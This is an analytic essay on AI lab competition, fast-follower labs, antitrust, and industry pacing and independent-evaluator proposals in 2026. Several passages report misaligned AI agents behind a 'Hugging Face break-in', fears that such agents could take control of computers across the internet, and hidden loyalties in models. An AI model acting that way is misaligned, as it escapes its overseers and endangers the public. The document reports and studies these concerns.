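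The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow. AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots, so the cost of a task may rise even as the price per word falls. Security concerns could tie customers more closely to large companies that sell AI and protection together. The labs also rely on a small number of suppliers. In 2023, three companies had 74 per cent of the global cloud computing market, and Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for the chips most used in AI.

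### One more follower among several

If several labs already compete, one more lowers prices only slightly. In the example above, suppose a second follower is seven months behind and its model is worth about $77. If the nearer follower withdrew, the leader could raise its price only from $30 to $33. Open-weight models also limit prices.

An extra lab is more valuable against a runaway research lead, but only if it is among the labs closest to the leader. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly level and well ahead of everyone else, so another lab could not easily have replaced either as a check on the other. If the closest follower withdrew, the leader would gain the most time to be careful but also the most freedom to abuse its position.

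A follower that looks redundant now could still be useful as insurance, because it could become the only one left if more labs drop out. In 2024, three AI start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.ai, let larger companies take on their staff or technology, and rising training costs seem to have contributed. New entrants might replace the labs that leave. Korinek and Vipra point out that xAI reached third place in the users' ranking within 17 months of its founding. But entry has become much more expensive. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026.

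A close follower might also drive other labs out of the market sooner, even though it is meant to preserve competition if they leave. When labs sell close substitutes at little more than the cost of running them, they can't easily recover what they spent on training. Another lab selling a matching model makes this harder for all of them, and the weakest may quit first. Fierce competition now can therefore be followed by a monopoly later, as happened among the internet platforms.

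A second lab is also a weaker check if it depends on the same companies as the leader. Google competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it and supplied it with cloud computing. A lab that needs a rival's chips and money may hesitate to challenge it.

### Whether a careful lab is a better check

A lab's reasons for building models make no difference to whether it holds down prices, but a safety-focused lab has some advantages in exposing abuse of power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging projects would leave fewer organisations with both the expertise and the incentive to expose a developer's malpractice. Any serious rival has an incentive to embarrass the leader, but a lab that has spent years studying deception in AI models is more likely to recognise a hidden loyalty in a model.

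A careful lab can also keep up with the leader without giving everyone dangerous abilities. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that hacking skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview will soon spread to other labs and eventually to open models. A small group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment without overwhelming force. If so, a follower that sells such a model to anyone reduces the leader's advantage but makes other attacks on governments easier.

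However, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, those partners got abilities that their competitors couldn't buy. The OECD warns that such selective access can favour large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance.

A follower's commitment to restraint can also weaken its check on the leader. If the follower will never go beyond the leader's released models, the leader can count on being the only developer with the newest abilities for as long as it keeps them private. A less scrupulous rival would try to develop them first, which is worse for safety but shortens the time the leader has them to itself. Adding a safety-focused lab to the frontier reduces each rival's advantage over the others, but the lab's leaders are one more small group of people who might misuse powerful AI.

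### The dispute over a joint slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to pace frontier AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly agreed the same day. Smaller companies objected that a slowdown would protect the leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a UAE-backed developer of open-source AI, predicted that after a freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate". He estimated that his institute was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few labs with the most computing power, money and customers.

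Whether they are right depends on what the slowdown limits. If every lab stopped, Bellamy's six-month gap would last as long as the freeze. If every lab moved at half speed, his institute would need a year to reach the leaders' present level. But if the rule capped capability, only labs at the cap would have to wait, and the others could catch up. A cap would therefore weaken the leaders' market position, but it would also bring more labs close to the frontier, which was Bostrom's worry about openness.

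The Chinese state newspaper China Daily made a similar objection about countries. It called the proposed arrangement a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The objection had some basis, since Amodei had openly said he wanted to keep China from overtaking.

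On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their claim that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to what the complaint calls a "shortcut", in which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking for regulation.

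The evidence Huamani describes for an agreement consists of public statements. In one from July, senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But that statement asked the government to support a global effort, a kind of request the plaintiffs say they accept. Public approval of an essay also isn't obviously a pact, since it didn't require any of the companies to do anything. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work.

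Even an unsuccessful suit could make companies more cautious about coordinating. If the plaintiffs' view of the law is correct, a lab may slow down alone but may not agree with its rivals to slow down together. A lab with a close follower risks losing its lead if it slows down alone. Under the plaintiffs' view, antitrust law would therefore make a large lead more valuable for safety, because a lab that has one can pause without anyone's consent, while two labs that are level would need a law or a waiver to pause together.

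### Limiting a leader without a rival

Some economists see safety advantages in having fewer firms. Vipra and Korinek suggest that companies in a concentrated market may take more account of the risks their AI creates. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare. A single company doesn't need an agreement with anyone to slow down, but it would still count only its own losses from a disaster.

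Vipra and Korinek propose regulating a dominant AI developer somewhat like an electricity company. Regulators would ensure that its prices were reasonable, its models met standards of safety and reliability, and other businesses could buy access on equal terms. This could give customers much of what they would get from a close follower.

Forethought suggests stronger measures for a leader with a runaway research advantage. Outsiders would oversee how the leader trained and used its AI. The leader would have to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and sell other labs the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in methods. Selling the weights would create followers a set distance behind the leader. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so a tenth corresponds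 to roughly 20 months of growth, or less once better methods are included. These followers would be much further behind than today's, which would leave the leader time for safety work, but they could still use the weights as a starting point for a race of their own.

Forethought nevertheless concludes, very tentatively, that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because rules are easier to remove than competitors. A company with competitors must keep selling good products to survive, whereas a monopolist shares its technology only because a policy requires it, and it may become powerful enough to get the policy changed. A single national project would also work closely with the government meant to supervise it. An international project might avoid dependence on one government. Forethought explores that idea in *The International AGI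 Project Series* (2026), but mostly as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to continue.

That conclusion rests on two judgements that a critic of followers could dispute. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10 per cent, and they acknowledge that a higher figure could make a single project preferable. Someone who starts from the 75 per cent in Gan's main example would accept a much greater risk of monopoly to reduce racing. The researchers also think governments could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing between Western labs. But in September 2026, President Trump opposed a slowdown and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A government unwilling to restrain several competing labs might not restrain a monopolist either, in which case a rival would be one of the few checks left.

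## Whether a following lab gains influence over safety

Anthropic's founders had another reason for staying near the frontier. They expected a careful lab to make the rest of the industry more careful, an effect Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes several ways this can happen. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that a careful lab publishes. Good researchers prefer to work for responsible companies, so rivals copy responsible practices to compete for staff. Detailed reports on risk also help the public oversee the industry.

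Amodei acknowledges a conflict in this strategy, writing that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a lab still has some influence when it isn't leading. A fast follower might therefore keep much of the influence while doing less to speed up the field. That depends on whether a lab needs the best model to have influence, a model as good as the leader's, or only access to another lab's model.

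### Studying current models

Safety researchers seem to need recent models. In his September essay, Amodei argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reason to have a recent model, but it need not be the best one, because a lab that matches the leader's releases can study nearly all the same behaviour a few weeks or months later. It would miss only dangers that are new in the leader's unreleased models.

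Outside evaluators often need more than access to a finished model. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues that tests just before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. It proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, which would let them study frontier models without building any.

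According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Outsiders have rarely had such access. The researchers had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

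A lab with its own model can study it indefinitely without needing a rival's permission. It can also train the model differently to see whether a problem disappears, while outside researchers usually have to study the training the developer chose. A follower therefore gains a research advantage from owning a model close to the frontier, even if it doesn't sell the model. Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, in December 2022, three months before it released Claude.

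### Setting an example

Amodei's main evidence that rivals copy Anthropic comes from recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A lab probably needs strong models and plenty of money to attract people with several offers, but a close follower could have both.

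Amodei doesn't name any practice that spread this way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention a safety practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also uses Amodei's footnote to argue against him, reasoning that a lab has less reason to race for first place if it can set an example from second.

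Frontier safety policies allow a better test, because their dates are public and Anthropic published the first one while it was still behind OpenAI. In such a policy, a company states which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will require if it finds them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside groups propose using tests for dangerous capabilities to guide training and release |
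| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces a team to prepare for severe risks, and says it is writing a policy |
| 27 October 2023 | Six companies publish accounts of their safety practices at the British government's request |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
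| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |

Within eight months of Anthropic's safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies with the same basic design. All three linked safeguards to levels of danger, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind called Critical Capability Levels.

However, Anthropic did not invent the design alone. Researchers at all three companies had helped propose its main elements in May. ARC Evals, the non-profit that later became METR, had also been developing the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and it advised Anthropic. Some of the influence therefore belongs to a group that had no frontier model.

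Governments also pushed companies to act. Before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and listed "responsible capability scaling" first among its recommended practices. OpenAI announced its team six days before that summit, and Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Competition for recruits wouldn't explain those dates, though the summits may only have set a deadline for policies the companies already wanted.

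Anthropic probably brought such policies about sooner, partly by giving officials a working example to show other companies. As a follower, Anthropic adopted a policy and showed that a developer could still do business under one, whereas an outside group could only have proposed one. Governments then spread the idea to companies that had little reason to copy Anthropic, including IBM and Samsung, which both signed in Seoul.

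The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. This promise soon weakened. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later OpenAI added its clause on careless rivals, and in 2026 Anthropic made its commitment to pause depend on being ahead. Each company could now weaken its own promises in response to careless rivals, so careless practices could spread through the same policies as careful ones.

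The policies still had some effect. The Hugging Face break-in might have led OpenAI to pause training in August 2026 even without them, but the Critical threshold in its framework gave OpenAI a reason to take precautions with Astra before tests had shown that the model had reached that threshold.

A law can require a safety policy without requiring it to be strict. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Anthropic wrote one to comply, in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that a company can give the state one document and follow another. He expects less careful developers to find such requirements easy to satisfy on paper.

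### Speaking as a follower and as a leader

Anthropic took part in policy discussions in Washington long before it led the industry. On 4 May 2023, less than two months after it released Claude, Amodei attended a White House meeting with the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July he testified to a Senate committee about the risks of AI. The other witnesses at that hearing were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both university professors, so being invited clearly did not require a leading model or even one that matched the leader's.

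When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Anthropic was no longer a follower. He wanted a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take control of computers across the internet.

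He proposed three steps, and Anthropic promised to take one of them, letting in independent evaluators, whether or not others did. The evaluators would have continuing access like that of an employee, and would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. The other two steps were coordination among developers in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

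Both kinds of coordination depend on the evaluators, because outsiders can't see how fast a company's AI is improving itself. The New Indian Express contrasts this with arms control, where satellites could count missiles. A data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour, Altman agreed soon afterwards, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct. Only Altman matched a specific promise, saying that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk added that research was unlikely to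 slow, though companies could hold back what they developed.

| Proposal | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Evaluators at Anthropic | METR had begun work with employee-like access in mid-October |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Four organisations had signed agreements for narrower access |
| Shared limits in democratic countries | OpenAI and Anthropic were still calling for common rules |
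| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that METR would publish its assessments, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. The METR team has six researchers, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

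OpenAI began setting its own terms for outside assessors in September. Within ten days of Altman's pledge, it published principles that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI chooses which employees the team can speak to. METR can set its own priorities only within one selected training run. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.

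In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's arrangement also falls short of full employee-like access.

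OpenAI copied a weaker form of Anthropic's practice about a month later, which gives the "race to the top" some support. But OpenAI had other reasons to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* points to the White House Accord, in which companies promised independent assessments, and to a lawsuit by California over 80 alleged loss-of-control incidents. California sued in the same week as the announcement, presumably too late to have prompted four negotiated agreements. The Accord, which dates from September, is a more plausible cause.

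OpenAI also did not need Amodei to persuade it that slowing down might be necessary. It had already paused some training in August, and Altman said that pacing had been a major subject inside the company for weeks. The essay also appeared less than two months before congressional elections, when lawmakers were calling for action. Berkowitz suggests that companies may have had to put safety first in public to avoid stricter rules written without their input.

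Amodei's position probably still mattered. If a follower asks for a slowdown, the leader can suspect it of wanting time to catch up. A leader that offers to slow down risks losing its lead unless its rivals slow down too, so a promise to slow down alone is more persuasive than a call for everyone to stop.

Anthropic's leading position had much less effect on governments. Trump rejected the idea within days. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that by October Altman was presenting three proposals for pacing to OpenAI's staff, and predicted that agreement among all the frontier developers would be difficult.

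### Influence without a frontier model

Some people influenced this debate without ever running an AI lab. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. His warnings received worldwide attention, and he soon joined Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But attention alone didn't make companies slow down. When Bengio and many others called for a six-month pause in March 2023, no leading developer paused.

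METR has had a more direct effect on company practice. It helped design frontier safety policies and investigated the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei named as one of his two reasons for proposing a slowdown. Amodei linked to METR's findings when he described the agents' behaviour. Critics could also judge OpenAI's agreements against the assessment methods that METR proposed in October.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has no frontier model either, but it tested versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. Like METR, it depends on companies for access, and a developer can offer less than evaluators want, as OpenAI did in November. The evaluators then have to accept the terms or learn even less.

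Company employees already have access. Amodei linked his phrase "pacing the frontier" to a statement of the same name that AI company employees had signed before he wrote his essay. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Coxon's resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream.

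The public listened to Coxon partly because he had worked at frontier labs. A safety-focused lab may therefore increase the number of informed people who can warn the public, although such people also work at labs with other priorities. To have this influence, they need to have seen the lab's most capable systems, but the lab doesn't need to match its rivals' products.

Unlike these outsiders, a frontier developer can show that a lab can take a precaution that slows it down and still compete. In November Amodei confirmed the six-week delay that InfoCity had reported. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called the delay very substantial, given that American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". No incident had forced the delay, and he said Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

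Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose that day, by about 9 per cent according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* and by 16 per cent according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Other news may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic had also continued its smaller-scale research, so it may lose less than six weeks. Still, the rise makes it harder for a rival to claim that its shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

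OpenAI responded the same day with an essay rather than a delay of its own. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, with safeguards required at each new level. They also wanted common standards so that careful companies wouldn't lose ground to faster ones. OpenAI pointed to its September pause, which it said had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

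### Whether success changes the lab

The main objection to seeking influence this way is that a lab has to succeed commercially to stay near the frontier, and success may change what it is willing to say and do. Anthropic stopped holding its releases behind the frontier and later loosened its promise to pause. It then went public, raising $81.3 billion in November 2026, so it now has shareholders who expect growth.

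On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that while METR was still conducting its review, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings and said the company had removed details of what was driving the speedup, partly because they were commercially sensitive and partly because they might help other developers go faster.

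Anthropic had invited METR to do the review and gave it unreleased test scores and interviews with staff, even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. This suggests that commercial interests had not come to decide everything it disclosed. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Examples include its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview and the training delay. But these show only that Anthropic will accept some losses, and it still decides how large they should be.

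Critics also see a commercial motive in Amodei's calls for regulation. Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly while Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their proposals were a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic partly met his challenge with its later delay.

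A leaked bill gave the critics more evidence. UA.News, citing Semafor, reports that the draft, which Anthropic had promoted in Congress, became public in October, and that one of its main lobbyists then promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this debate fits the usual pattern of capture, which develops slowly and mostly in private. He thinks companies lose power over an issue as it becomes more prominent. By the end of November, Amodei was saying that in most areas, states should be free to set stricter rules than a federal law.

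A company that depends on selling frontier models is still unlikely to support banning them. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers stopping development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would determine that. Anthropic's own rule is that its evaluators should hold no shares in it, which amounts to admitting that people with money at stake may be slower to notice the danger.
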